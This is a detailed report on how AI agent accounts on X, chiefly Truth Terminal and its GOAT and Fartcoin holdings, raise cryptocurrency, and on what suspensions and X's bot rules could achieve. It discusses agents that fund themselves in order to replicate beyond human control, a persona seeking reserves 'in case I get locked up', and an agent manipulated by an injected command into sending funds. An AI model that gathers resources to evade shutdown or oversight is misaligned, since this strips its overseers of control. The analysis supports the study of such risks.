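# Suspending social media accounts to stop AI agents from raising money

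## How an AI account turns attention into money

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to work towards a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Since 2024, some agents have had accounts on social networks such as X (formerly Twitter), and a few of those accounts have brought in a lot of money, mostly in cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X, was the first well-known example. X can remove such an account at any time, but it has no control over the cryptocurrency the account has already attracted, because that money is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep in sync and no single company runs.

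A persona account is a social media account that speaks as an AI character, regardless of who approves its posts. Its operator is the person or company that runs the agent and usually holds its passwords and keys. A patron gives the agent money or publicity without running it. These roles are easy to confuse. A headline about an AI that made a million dollars may describe either a program that pays its own running costs or a person who owns a popular account and a wallet. A suspension means something different in each case.

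### From a post to a payment

A model generates the text, in a character that the operator has given it through instructions or further training. Some operators read the drafts and post the ones they like on X. Others let a program post, either through X's official programming interface (API), which requires X's permission, or by clicking and typing on the ordinary website as a person would (browser automation), which X forbids. If the character is funny or strange enough, people follow it, quote it and argue with it. Some of those people own cryptocurrency and can easily pay the character or bet on a token named after it.

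The money goes into a wallet, which consists of a blockchain address and a secret key. Anyone can send money to the address, but only someone with the key can move it out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that cryptocurrency is the obvious money for an agent because it has no legal identity to show a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes how agents come to hold and spend it. The exchange Coinbase publishes AgentKit, a set of tools that lets an agent manage a wallet. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents, offers a "Token Launcher" agent that issues tokens and publicizes them. Developers can also run an agent inside a trusted execution environment, sealed hardware whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. If the key stays inside that hardware, the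 operator may have no way to take the money back, but more often the operator keeps a copy of the key.

A bank can freeze an account or reverse a mistaken payment, but usually nobody can do this on a blockchain. Marino and Juels cite AIxbt, a popular agent that sent $100,000 in the cryptocurrency ether to an attacker who had slipped it a command. Some control remains with exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, companies that keep keys for their customers, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar), some of whom can freeze their tokens in anyone's wallet. Social networks have none of these controls. Marino and Juels expect that agents could get round many of them by using lax exchanges or mixing services that hide where funds came from. They also concede that blockchains are not fully independent, and that this would make the harms they describe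 milder.

Much of the money comes from memecoins, tokens that carry no claim on any earnings and whose price depends on attention. Mancino (2025), in *The Memecoin Phenomenon*, studied Pump.fun, a launchpad where anyone can create and trade a new token within minutes. On its busiest day in late 2024, users created about 69,000 tokens there, 71% of all those created on the Solana blockchain. A new token first trades on a bonding curve, a rule that raises the price with every purchase. Once buyers have put in around 85 SOL (Solana's own currency), according to Blockworks' *Pump.fun*, the token moves to a liquidity pool, a shared reserve of SOL and the token that traders buy from and sell to automatically. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and a large sale in a small pool lowers it a lot. Fewer than 2% of the tokens Mancino tracked ever left the bonding curve. Tokens cost almost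 nothing to make, but their creators still need attention, which a persona account with a large audience can supply.

### Five streams of income

Donations are the simplest method. The account posts a wallet address, and people send money because they like the character or want the experiment to continue. Whoever has the wallet's private key controls the money. Donations may trickle in after the account stops posting, because old posts and screenshots still show the address, but most new donors presumably come from new posts.

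Gifts of tokens look similar on the blockchain but have a different motive. Someone who has launched a memecoin sends some of it, unasked, to the agent's address, hoping the agent will promote it. Whoever holds the private key to that address controls the tokens, whatever they are worth. Since the sender is in effect paying for a future post, these gifts should stop soon after the account can no longer post.

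An agent gets richer when the tokens already in its wallet rise in price, even if nobody sends it anything. Truth Terminal's holding of one memecoin passed $1 million this way, which Marino and Juels attribute to promotion. New posts by the agent help keep a token's price up, but traders, journalists and other accounts can also draw attention to it, as can news of a suspension.

A launchpad collects a fee on each trade of a token and pays a share of it, called the creator fee, to a wallet named when the token was created. The recipient claims the money later, and CoinMarketCap's *Pump.fun Overhauls Creator Fees Amid Launch Spike* reports that unclaimed fees do not expire. When Pump.fun's exchange introduced creator fees in 2025, creators received 0.05% of each trade, according to The Block's *Pump.Fun’s DEX PumpSwap introduces revenue-sharing for token creators*. The rates have since risen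 for most tokens. Fire Doji's *Transaction Fees on Pump.fun* lists 0.30% for tokens still on the bonding curve and for the smallest tokens that have left it, and 0.95% for tokens with a total market value of 420 to 1,470 SOL. The rate then falls gradually to 0.05% above 98,000 SOL. On $1 million of trades, a creator would receive $3,000 at 0.30%, $9,500 at 0.95% and $500 at 0.05%.

These fees depend on trading volume, so creators can earn as much from a falling price as from a rising one if trading is busy. Nicolai Søndergaard, an analyst at the blockchain research firm Nansen, told Fortune (2025) about the creators of President Trump's memecoins, "You only care that there is continuous volume." Those creators took more than $1.3 million in fees in the week after they announced a dinner for the top holders. An agent can therefore earn creator fees without posting again, as long as people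 have a reason to trade. In principle, a suspension that triggers heavy selling could raise the fee income for a few days.

X also pays accounts directly through its Original Content Rewards Program, which replaced an older revenue-sharing scheme in September 2026. Every two weeks, the program pays for views by X's paying subscribers in their home timelines. To qualify, an account needs at least 500 verified followers and 500,000 qualifying views in the previous 90 days. X holds the money until the payout, and the recipient must pass an identity check by the payment company Stripe, so the money goes to a human being or a registered business. Content "created or posted using automated means" is ineligible. A fully automated account that openly says so should therefore earn nothing from the program, and neither should an operator who posts a model's text by hand, since the text was still created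 by automated means. The income stops almost as soon as the account stops posting.

### Stock, flow and influence

Suspending an agent's account affects its new income but does not remove tokens already in its wallet. The dollar value of those tokens may still fall if the suspension frightens traders. The paper value of a memecoin holding is the number of tokens times the last price, but a large sale usually brings in less because the sale itself drives the price down. Measuring a suspension's effect on an agent's wealth therefore requires the number of tokens, their price and the depth of the trading pool, though headlines tend to report only the price.

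Influence, the ability to get people to read, trade, donate, or argue on the agent's behalf, is separate from the money an agent holds. An agent can have a lot of influence and no money, or the reverse. Influence can also outlast an account, because followers may move to another network and patrons can keep talking about the character from their own accounts. The agent can then start receiving money again months later from an audience that X thought it had dispersed.

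### What a platform can do

X lists its enforcement measures in *Our range of enforcement options*, *Automation rules*, and *Authenticity* (2025), its policy on fake accounts and spam. The measures differ considerably in what they leave in place.

| Measure | What X does | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting reach | Drops posts from search, trends and timelines, or ranks them lower among replies | Post as before, to fewer readers |
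| Labelling | Shows readers that software runs the account, or that X has limited a post | Post as before |
| Blocking a link | Warns readers about a web address or refuses it | Write a wallet address or a token's name as plain text |
| Ending payments | Removes the account from the rewards programme | Post, and collect every other kind of income |
| Read-only mode | Stops posts, reposts and likes for a time | Read, and send direct messages to followers |
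| API revocation | Withdraws software's permission to read and post through the official interface | Log in and post by hand |
| Suspension of one account | Removes the account, for a time or for good | Appeal, or move to another network |
| Suspension of linked accounts | Removes other accounts that it attributes to the same holder | Appeal, or move to another network |

Revoking API access restricts some accounts more than others. X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API* describes a type of account with no password and no login, on which software acts only through a token that the owner can revoke. Such an account cannot post without API access. A persona account with an ordinary password loses its automation, but its operator can still post manually. An operator who turns to browser automation instead risks permanent suspension under X's *Developer Guidelines*.

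Suspending linked accounts is the measure that affects the operator personally. X reserves the right to suspend any account, whatever its age, that it believes the same holder is using to evade an earlier suspension. It also counts having someone else run an account on the holder's behalf as evasion. PiunikaWeb reported that in February 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that accounts without a human tapping on the screen risked suspension, along with their associated accounts. That threat is probably a stronger deterrent than anything X could do to the agent alone because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, agents are less responsive than people to financial, legal and reputational concerns.

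Assessing any of these measures by X requires knowing how much of each of the five streams stops, for how long, and who decides. X decides on the suspension and hears the appeal, but it does not control whether traders keep trading, whether a launchpad keeps paying fees, or whether the operator opens an account elsewhere, sells the tokens or gives up.

### Why the income matters for control

These sums interest AI risk researchers because money can keep an agent running after its operator loses interest or control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists making money to fund operations as a component of autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself onto new machines and keep running there without human help. Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency is itself close to being a dangerous capability, since an agent can use it to rent computers and install copies of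 itself on them.

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs, which include running the model, other tools, servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. They cite one model whose makers put its running cost at about a dollar an hour, or around $720 a month. A creator fee of 0.95% would cover that from about $76,000 of trades, while a fee of 0.05% would require $1.44 million. These figures leave out servers and the other costs, but they suggest that a small audience might be enough. An agent that already had $100,000 in spendable funds could pay a dollar an hour for more than eleven years, so cutting off new income would hardly slow it down.

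Spore.fun, an experiment on the Solana blockchain, explicitly linked agents' survival to attention. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), each agent had its own token and could produce two "child" agents once the token's total value reached $500,000. This was a paper value, so a burst of excitement among traders could push a token to the threshold without anyone having $500,000 to spend. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun as evidence that agents can already hold wallets and social accounts and pay for their own computing, "with no human able to reach in and stop them".

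Qu and colleagues found no fully self-sovereign agent in existence when they wrote in April 2026. An agent that covers its own costs but runs on one host, or behind one account that requires a verified identity, stops when somebody shuts down that host or account, however much money it has. They add that most existing crypto agents depend on a single source of income, usually a memecoin, which makes them vulnerable to changes in platform policy. If so, a social network has real leverage over them. They also name account suspension and API throttling (slowing down a program's access) among the main risks for such agents, and infer that these risks give developers a reason to build agents that depend on no single platform.

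How long the leverage lasts depends partly on what else agents can sell. Qu and colleagues doubted that agents could support themselves through ordinary work, citing a 2025 success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. But they expected more kinds of work to become profitable as models become more efficient and computing gets cheaper. An agent that can find buyers for such work can earn money without followers.

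## Truth Terminal: donations, GOAT and a wallet its creator controlled

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, made Truth Terminal in 2024. According to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey trained the open-source language model Llama further on conversations with Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic. Truth Terminal's money came from people who liked its posts on X or hoped to profit from others reading them, since it had no work to sell.

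Ayrey had earlier set two copies of Claude talking to each other endlessly and published the transcripts on a website, Infinite Backrooms. In one, the models invented a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey told Pirate Wires in 2025 that he had then tried to train a copy of himself, but a coding mistake filled the training data with things he had said that made Claude refuse. The resulting model was crude, funny and fixated on goatse, and he gave it an account on X.

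### The grant

Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the account's first posts to June 2024, while Pirate Wires dates them to July. The Information reports that the account had a few dozen followers when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began following it and joking with it that summer. Pirate Wires says it had 8,000 followers by the end of its first week.

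Andreessen and the account negotiated a grant in public. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* says the account asked for a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* quotes the account as wanting the last sum "in case I get locked up" or could no longer make money for some other reason. A language model wrote this, so it is poor evidence of planning, but it describes quite well the kind of reserve that a suspension cannot take away. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted. Protos dates the transfer to 9 July.

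Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, and that both men played up the story of a self-directed machine for fun. This bears on whether a donor can be held responsible for what an agent does later. The grant also advertised the account. During the negotiation, the account had proposed a token that only people who interacted with it enough could buy. Squiffs says users promptly began "farming" interactions, hoping to qualify, and that this tailed off until October.

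### A stranger launches GOAT

By October the account was posting about a new species of goatse called "Goatseus Maximus". An anonymous user of the launchpad Pump.fun created a memecoin with that name and the ticker GOAT, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* lists GOAT's lowest price as about two thousandths of a cent, on 10 October 2024.

The AI did not launch GOAT, though many people believed it had. Protos reports that Ayrey acknowledged neither he nor the model created the coin, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) credit an anonymous developer in *Truth Terminal*. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) reports that Andreessen denied owning any GOAT or having any connection to it.

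People who had bought GOAT then kept mentioning it in replies to the account until it posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." Squiffs says the token's total market value rose from $4,000 at launch to $19 million, helped by these posts. Protos put the value at $150 million on Monday 14 October and $225 million on Tuesday, when Arkham already put it above $300 million. On 24 October Unchained reported that it had reached $711 million, at 70 cents a token, and that the number of holders had risen from 4,000 to 40,000. The price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November, which made the roughly one billion tokens in circulation worth about $1.36 billion on paper.

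It is hard to say how much of this the endorsement caused, because Andreessen's fame and heavy press coverage also contributed. A smaller episode on 23 October gives clearer evidence that a single offhand remark from the account could move the price of a small token, at least for a while. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the exchange Coinbase, asked the account whether it would like a wallet. The account replied by asking what species "Russell" was. Some traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and Unchained reports that trading in a dog-themed memecoin called RUSSELL picked up soon afterwards and its price jumped.

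### Gifts from people with coins to promote

On 12 October the account posted an address on the Solana blockchain for receiving GOAT. People also sent other tokens. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a coin could send some there and people watching the wallet would see the coin's name. Less than two weeks after GOAT's launch, the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them with no real value.

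One of the larger gifts was a token called SCOOP. Fans searching the Infinite Backrooms transcripts found a rough plan for it that gave half the supply to a character called Tim. Somebody created the token and sent that half to Truth Terminal. Blockworks valued the gift at over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day.

Fartcoin, a memecoin based on another joke from the account's posts, eventually mattered more. Squiffs reports in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar* that early buyers sent part of the supply to the wallet. CoinGape counted 20 million tokens, worth $40,000 when they arrived and more than $127,000 within hours.

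Sources disagree even about how the wallet got its GOAT. Blockworks says that users gave it nearly two million. BlockBeats' *What does Truth Terminal's wallet contain* (2024) examined the wallet's transactions and found that on 13 October it had swapped 500 million units of another token, which BlockBeats calls "fake" GOAT, for 1.86 million real GOAT. That would account for nearly all of the 1.93 million GOAT it held. BlockBeats' account is more specific and probably right. If so, whoever held the wallet's key made a very good trade the day after the address was posted.

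Published values for the wallet differ widely, sometimes within a day of each other. The lowest figure for late October comes from CryptoRank's *“Truth Terminal” Turns $50k into $3.9M Trading Solana Memecoins*, whose title wrongly suggests that the bot grew Andreessen's grant by trading. The December figure comes from CoinGape's *Truth Terminal’s Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings*, which uses Arkham data. It is undated but fits the days around 19 December, when McGrath (2024) reported in *Ew* that Fartcoin had passed $1 billion in market value. The January figure comes from Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*.

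| Date | Value on paper | Main contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | $656,000 | GOAT, $635,000 | Arkham |
| 24 October 2024 | $3.9 million | GOAT, Fartcoin, Shoggoth | CryptoRank |
| 24 October 2024 | About $9.4 million | GOAT, $1.4 million; other tokens, $8 million | Unchained |
| 25 October 2024 | Over $20 million | "Fake" GOAT, $10.8 million; PlanetAI, $5.8 million | BlockBeats |
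| About 19 December 2024 | Over $40 million | Fartcoin, $25 million | CoinGape |
| 23 January 2025 | $43 million | Some 500 memecoins | Vasileva |

Much of the spread in October comes from tokens that hardly anyone was buying. The wallet held about 80% of all PlanetAI, and BlockBeats noted that trading in it was very thin, so the $5.8 million was little more than a paper value. Fartcoin, by contrast, had a large and busy market by December, when the gift that had been worth $40,000 in October was worth $25 million.

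### Who chose the posts and who held the keys

Ayrey has described his role in several ways. In July 2024 he said that the account's posts were "its own" but that he filtered them beforehand for bigotry ("isms") and "infohazards", ideas that might harm readers. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that in October he wrote that the model had written every post itself and that he had not fed information into its prompts. He told Agnew that he "selects branches", meaning that the model produces alternative continuations and he works through them towards the ones that seem new. He also told Pirate Wires that he does not let it post some things.

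These statements are compatible, because the model wrote the words and Ayrey decided which of them the public saw. Someone with enough drafts to choose from can steer an account a long way without writing any of its posts. But there is some evidence that Ayrey did not steer this one towards GOAT. The Information reports that he did not prompt the endorsement. When users complained about the promotion, he answered that all of the model's branches were currently "coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how it handled mentions from other users.

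Other users also influenced the posts, because the model was responding to what they wrote to it, and by October much of that was about coins. According to Pirate Wires, it once posted about a token because a user had threatened to throw the model into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its interactions with crypto accounts. Several outlets called the account "semi-autonomous", which seems fair for the posting, but Squiffs' description of a profile "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence" seems to overstate its independence.

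Ayrey controlled the wallet. Blockworks wrote in October that the bot could not sign transactions, and so could not move tokens, although CoinGape had called it an autonomous trader. The account posted on 23 October that it had no wallet. Ayrey had already disclosed that he managed the wallet and meant to hand it to a trust or similar legal entity, a statement IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* dates to 21 October. He wrote that its token holdings would stay as they were until there was a transparent process for governing it. BlockBeats then found two small purchases of new memecoins on 24 October, at 2 SOL each. If the wallet did make those purchases, they seem inconsistent with Ayrey's promise to leave its holdings unchanged.

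In the same disclosure, Ayrey said he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, all given to him by other people. He said he had not traded since the excitement began and would not for now, because he knew too much about how the model worked for trading to be fair.

### The foundation and the sale of Fartcoin

Ayrey announced the legal entity in January 2025. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes it as a foundation that manages the wallet and the project's intellectual property and is supposed to protect Truth Terminal from outside interference. Ayrey called it a short-term arrangement and said the eventual aim was an autonomous entity. Taxes were another motive. Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge bill based on their paper value.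 Pirate Wires says the foundation lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. People therefore still hold the wallet's keys and sign the contracts, though Ayrey no longer has to do so in his own name.

The foundation's first big decision was to sell Fartcoin. Ayrey and a finance committee had discussed in early January how to raise money without upsetting the market, and they accepted an offer from an anonymous buyer. The private sale went through at noon on 21 January, on the condition that the buyer would not resell in a way that moved the price. Vasileva reports that the foundation sold 15 million tokens. At the market price two days later, $1.45, they would be worth almost $22 million, but neither Vasileva nor ChainCatcher gives the price the buyer paid. A private buyer of that much of a memecoin would normally expect a discount.

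Truth Terminal kept about $7.4 million of Fartcoin. (Vasileva reports 5.1 billion tokens, but given that value, the number must be 5.1 million.) Part of the proceeds went into GOAT, and by late January the wallet held about 5 million GOAT tokens, around 0.5% of the supply, up from 1.9 million in October. Ayrey said the foundation could now afford to hire a team, make grants and buy computing hardware. Most of the other donated tokens went unsold because selling them would have crashed their prices.

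### Where things stood in 2026

Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* lists GOAT at $0.0138 on 12 August 2026, 99% below its November 2024 high, with a total market value of $13.8 million. If the foundation still held its 5 million GOAT on that date, they were worth about $69,000, not much more than Andreessen's original grant.

There is no known report that X played a part in GOAT's fall or ever suspended Truth Terminal's account, even briefly. The account had about a quarter of a million followers when Pirate Wires profiled it in 2025. GOAT's collapse shows that a memecoin can lose 99% of its value while the account that made it famous remains free to post, so a price that falls after a suspension might well have fallen anyway.

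### If X had suspended the account

X apparently never suspended Truth Terminal's account, so the effect of a suspension has to be inferred from who held what, and when. Creator fees and payments from X are possible sources of income, but they hardly matter here. Pump.fun's exchange did not pay creator fees until 2025, and a stranger had launched GOAT anyway. The published estimates of the wallet count only tokens, and none mentions payments from X. The remaining sources are donations, gifts of tokens and the rising price of tokens already in the wallet.

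Suspending Truth Terminal's X account in early July 2024, before Andreessen's grant, would very probably have prevented it. Andreessen found the account on X, bargained with it there and took the bitcoin address from one of its posts. The wallet did not yet hold any gifts that could gain value. GOAT might never have existed either, since it took its name from the account's posts. The Infinite Backrooms transcripts, including the goatse religion, would have stayed online. Traders did later find SCOOP in them, but they looked only because Truth Terminal was already famous.

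The weakness of suspending the account so early is that Ayrey would have lost only a few dozen followers, or at most a few thousand, and would still have had the model. He could have opened another account, at the risk of a second suspension for evading the first, or moved the character to a different network. No one can know whether Andreessen would have found it there. X would also have had little reason to single out an obscure joke account.

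A suspension would have cost the wallet most on 10 October 2024, after GOAT's launch but before the endorsement. It would not have affected whatever Ayrey had left of Andreessen's bitcoin. At Qu and colleagues' figure of a dollar an hour, $50,000 lasts more than five years, so the experiment could have continued off X. But the account had not yet posted its Solana address, so strangers would have had no obvious place to send GOAT, SCOOP or Fartcoin. Nearly everything in the wallet in December, when it held $40 million, began with those gifts.

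If X had suspended Truth Terminal's account, traders could still have bought and sold GOAT, but the token would have lost its best advertisement. But screenshots of the posts about Goatseus Maximus were already circulating, Andreessen had an enormous audience of his own, and "the AI that X silenced" would have made a good sales pitch. A much smaller boom seems most likely, though a suspension could conceivably have set off a bigger one.

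Suspending the character's account might also have redirected more of the gifts to its creator, Ayrey. People gave him 1.25 million GOAT directly, a holding that would have been worth $1.7 million at the November peak. He also had his own X account, where he could have posted an address for the character at any time. To prevent that, X would have had to suspend Ayrey as well.

A suspension in late December 2024, near the peak of the wallet's value, would have come too late to stop most of the money. New gifts and donations would probably have dwindled, but the 20 million Fartcoin, the GOAT and the several hundred other tokens would have remained in the wallet, and Ayrey could still have moved them.

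A suspension by X could have lowered the tokens' prices. GOAT and the smaller tokens depended heavily on the character and might have dropped sharply. Fartcoin was better protected. Binance, a large exchange, had listed futures on it, and its price had risen 200% in a week when GOAT fell 2%, which suggests that its buyers were no longer following Truth Terminal. Even if a suspension had halved the January price, the 15 million Fartcoin in the private sale would still have had a market value of nearly $11 million. X also couldn't have prevented the sale, which needed a willing buyer and a signature from whoever held the key. However, Ayrey would have lost the place where he explained his actions, including the foundation and the sale, which he announced on X. Holders who saw millions of tokens leave a suspended account's wallet without explanation might have rushed to sell.

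## What X's rules require of automated accounts

X allows bots, and none of its written rules forbids them from raising money. The rules mostly concern how software connects to the site, whom it contacts, and whether readers know what they are reading and who paid for it. An operator who follows them could probably run an AI character that promotes a cryptocurrency token every day. In the United States, however, X can suspend an account without showing that it broke a rule.

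X sets out its requirements for automated accounts in several documents. The *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, cover what a bot may do. The *Developer Guidelines* and *Developer Policy* apply to anyone who uses the API, and the authenticity policy of April 2025 applies to every account. These documents overlap, and they conflict in a few places.

### Labels, names and approval

A bot that posts through the API must carry an "Automated" label on its profile. X's *Developer Guidelines* also require the operator to state in the profile that the account is a bot and who runs it (the suggested wording is "Bot by @yourcompany"), and to link it to an account that a human manages. The label shows the linked account, as in X's example of a local weather account marked "automated by @sweetsuzzie". The passwordless bot accounts that X introduced for businesses in August 2026 all carry such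 a label, according to *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026).

X can use the label on an automated account to identify the operator's other account and suspend it too if the bot breaks the rules. Operators who omit the label hide this connection, but they commit a violation that X can punish without reviewing the bot's posts.

X's pages are less clear about which accounts need the label. *About automated account labels* defines automated accounts as those that perform programmed actions through the API, and describes a labelled account as "not human-run". X's list of profile labels refers instead to content that no human produced. A model wrote Truth Terminal's posts and Ayrey decided which ones to publish, so the account would seem to need a label under the list's description but perhaps not under the other page's. Both pages still present the label as a test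 feature, although the *Developer Guidelines* make it compulsory.

X may soon rely less on operators to label themselves. In November, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X was developing labels that its own systems would attach to individual posts to show whether and how someone had used AI. Account holders would be able to dispute them. The labels could also cover text that a person had copied from a model and posted by hand, which the bot rules barely address. X already asks the holders of suspected bot accounts for a selfie video, a face scan or a fingerprint (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*), but passing that check doesn't show who wrote the posts.

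X's authenticity policy applies even to accounts that a human runs by hand. It bans manufactured identities, including AI-generated profile photos, when an operator uses them to deceive people. It probably allows a character that is openly an AI, but not one with an invented human face and life story.

X restricts an AI character's replies more than its posts. It limits automated replies to people who haven't asked for them, and it also requires "prior written and explicit approval" for any bot that uses AI to write replies. The *Developer Guidelines* put the approval requirement under the heading "AI-Generated Content & Replies", which could cover every post a model writes, though their closing summary mentions only replies. A cautious operator would ask for approval under either reading. The requirement matters because conversation is much of what makes these accounts popular. A bot without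 approval would have to ignore messages like the ones that led Truth Terminal to endorse GOAT, or have a person answer them.

X lets one person have up to ten accounts for different purposes, and bots may share an operator if they do different jobs. X's example is a set of accounts that post when the Hubble Space Telescope passes over different cities. Ten AI characters with different interests might qualify, but ten that praise the same token would not, and X could make the operator choose one to keep. X also bans the sale of accounts, so an operator who wants to profit from a character's fame can sell its tokens but not the account.

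X reserves immediate permanent suspension for severe violations. For a first or isolated violation, it may temporarily lock the account or require its holder to delete some posts. Browser automation, however, can lead to permanent suspension.

### A persona that follows the rules

Suppose an operator creates an AI account that posts as a lighthouse keeper who complains about ships. The account carries the automated-account label, names its operator and links to her own account. It posts through the API on its own timeline and never replies to anyone. About once a day, it claims that LAMP, an imaginary memecoin, will outlast civilization. The operator has bought a million units of LAMP with her own money.

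This account does not clearly break any of X's rules. X permits automated posts "for entertainment, informational, or novelty purposes", and its *Developer Guidelines* treat an app that posts cryptocurrency prices on a schedule as informational. The operator profits if LAMP rises, but nobody is paying her to post, and X's rules on paid promotion mainly concern payment from others. No general rule requires account holders to disclose what they own.

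The closest thing to such a rule was a passage on the United Kingdom in an April 2024 version of X's *Paid Partnerships policy*, which X has since revised. The passage required anyone with a commercial interest in the brand they were posting about, such as a director, to make a disclosure. This would plausibly have applied to an operator who had created LAMP herself, but probably not to one who had only bought some.

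An operator can still break X's rules in several ways. Developers must describe their intended use when they apply for API access, and X treats the description as binding. If the operator registered a comedy bot and discovered LAMP later, she may have to tell X and wait for approval. She also needs a paid plan, because X limits free access to non-commercial use. X also asks developers whether their app has "real value beyond self-promotion", and warns that a "no" probably means a violation. That test is so vague that almost any persona with a token could fail it, though the operator could reasonably point to an audience that enjoys the jokes.

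The ban on automated posts about trending topics is more awkward. If the lighthouse keeper makes LAMP trend on X, its next automated post about LAMP breaks the rule, even though posting would be most useful then.

### When somebody pays for the praise

The requirements change if LAMP's promoters give the operator tokens in return for the posts. X's 2024 policy counted gifts and "other rewards or incentives" as compensation, so payment in memecoins counted too. Roboin's *What does "Paid partnership" on X posts mean* (2026) quotes the current requirement to switch on X's "Paid Partnership" disclosure. Previously a hashtag was enough, and X's *About rules and best practices with account behaviors* still calls for #ad.

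In June 2024, X banned paid posts about cryptocurrency, even when creators disclosed the payment. The ban was largely a response to undisclosed endorsements of tokens, according to Invezz's *X reopens platform to sponsored crypto posts after policy update* (2026). X lifted it in March 2026. Early reports claimed that the ban was still in force, until X's head of product, Nikita Bier, corrected them. Social Media Today noted that restrictions remained in some regions, and Payment Expert's *X bans crypto and financial influencer partnerships in UK and EU* (2026) lists the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia as places where creators still cannot publish such posts.

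Elsewhere, people who post by hand may now publish paid posts as long as they disclose the payment.

An operator who uses the API seems to face a stricter rule. Under the heading "Pay to engage", X forbids API users to "sell or receive monetary or virtual compensation for any X actions", and it lists posts among those actions. The passage begins with services that pay other people to engage on X, so an operator could argue that the rule covers only those services. Read literally, though, it forbids a bot to take tokens for a post, even if the bot discloses the deal.

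Unsolicited gifts, like the tokens that strangers sent Truth Terminal in October 2024, are harder to classify. X's policy at the time covered a user who "has been or may be compensated for a post". If the account then praised one of those coins, X could have treated the gift as payment and applied its ban on paid crypto posts. The account's defence would have been that it had made no agreement and could not stop strangers from sending tokens to a public address. X could have seen on the blockchain when each gift arrived, but not what the sender expected or whether the gift had influenced the model.

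Creator fees raise a similar problem. They depend on trading, so they are not obviously compensation for a post, but X's 2024 policy also treated a post as a paid partnership if it contained an affiliate link that might benefit the user who posted it. A link to a page where every purchase of LAMP earns the operator a fee closely resembles an affiliate link. The *Developer Guidelines* are stricter and allow an affiliate link only if, among other conditions, a user has asked for it.

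Donations are the easiest form of fundraising to reconcile with X's rules. A gift towards a bot's running costs does not pay for any particular post, and the rules do not prohibit posting a wallet address. X does ban scams, including "money-flipping schemes" (promises to multiply whatever people send) and schemes that build trust to extract money. Deliberately misleading donors about where their money is going could fall under that ban.

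| What the lighthouse keeper's operator does | Rule that applies | Would disclosure fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys LAMP and has the bot praise it | None clearly | Not needed, except perhaps in the UK |
| Asks honestly for donations | None clearly | Not needed |
| Takes tokens for a post and posts by hand | Paid partnerships | Yes, outside the UK, EU and Australia |
| Takes tokens for a post and posts through the API | Pay to engage | Apparently not |
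| Pays followers to repost the bot | Ban on buying engagement | No |
| Has a second bot repeat the praise | Duplicate accounts | No |
| Has the bot answer everyone who mentions LAMP | Approval and consent for AI replies | No |
| Has software click through the website | Ban on automation outside the API | No |

Most of the violations in the table would still be violations if LAMP were an ordinary product. X would therefore often suspend a fundraising bot for something other than fundraising, and the operator could correct the violation and keep raising money.

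### Bots on other platforms

Other networks also regulate how bots behave more than what they earn. Telegram gives bots their own type of account, with a visible label, and a bot cannot message people who have not contacted it first. Bluesky asks developers to let bots interact only with users who have opted in, for example by tagging the bot. Reddit requires developers to get approval before they use its API, and volunteer moderators can ban a bot from their community alone. Meta forbids automated access to Facebook and Instagram without its permission. It also expects a personal Facebook profile to represent a real person, so an AI character would normally need a page or professional account with a human administrator.

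Our lighthouse keeper could probably exist in some form on any of the four platforms. Telegram would be the least useful for attracting strangers, because they would have to message the bot first, though a bot can post to a channel that people have chosen to follow.

### Money that X holds

X holds some of its users' money through X Money, a payment service it launched on 27 July 2026. New customers need an X account "in good standing", according to *X Money can cut off your account over what you post* (Dina, 2026). Dina points out that X's paperwork describes a "stored value account", which differs from a deposit in the customer's own name at a bank.

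Even when donations are held in X Money, suspending the account usually doesn't affect them, according to 9to5Mac's *X Money FAQ*. X cuts off access to X Money only when it suspends an account under its policies on child safety or on violent and hateful entities, and then it mails the customer a cheque for the balance. After any other suspension, the customer can keep using every feature of the service "with no interruption". Neither policy covers spam, a missing label or a scripted browser, so if X suspended the lighthouse keeper for any of these, the operator could still spend any donations she had collected through X Money.

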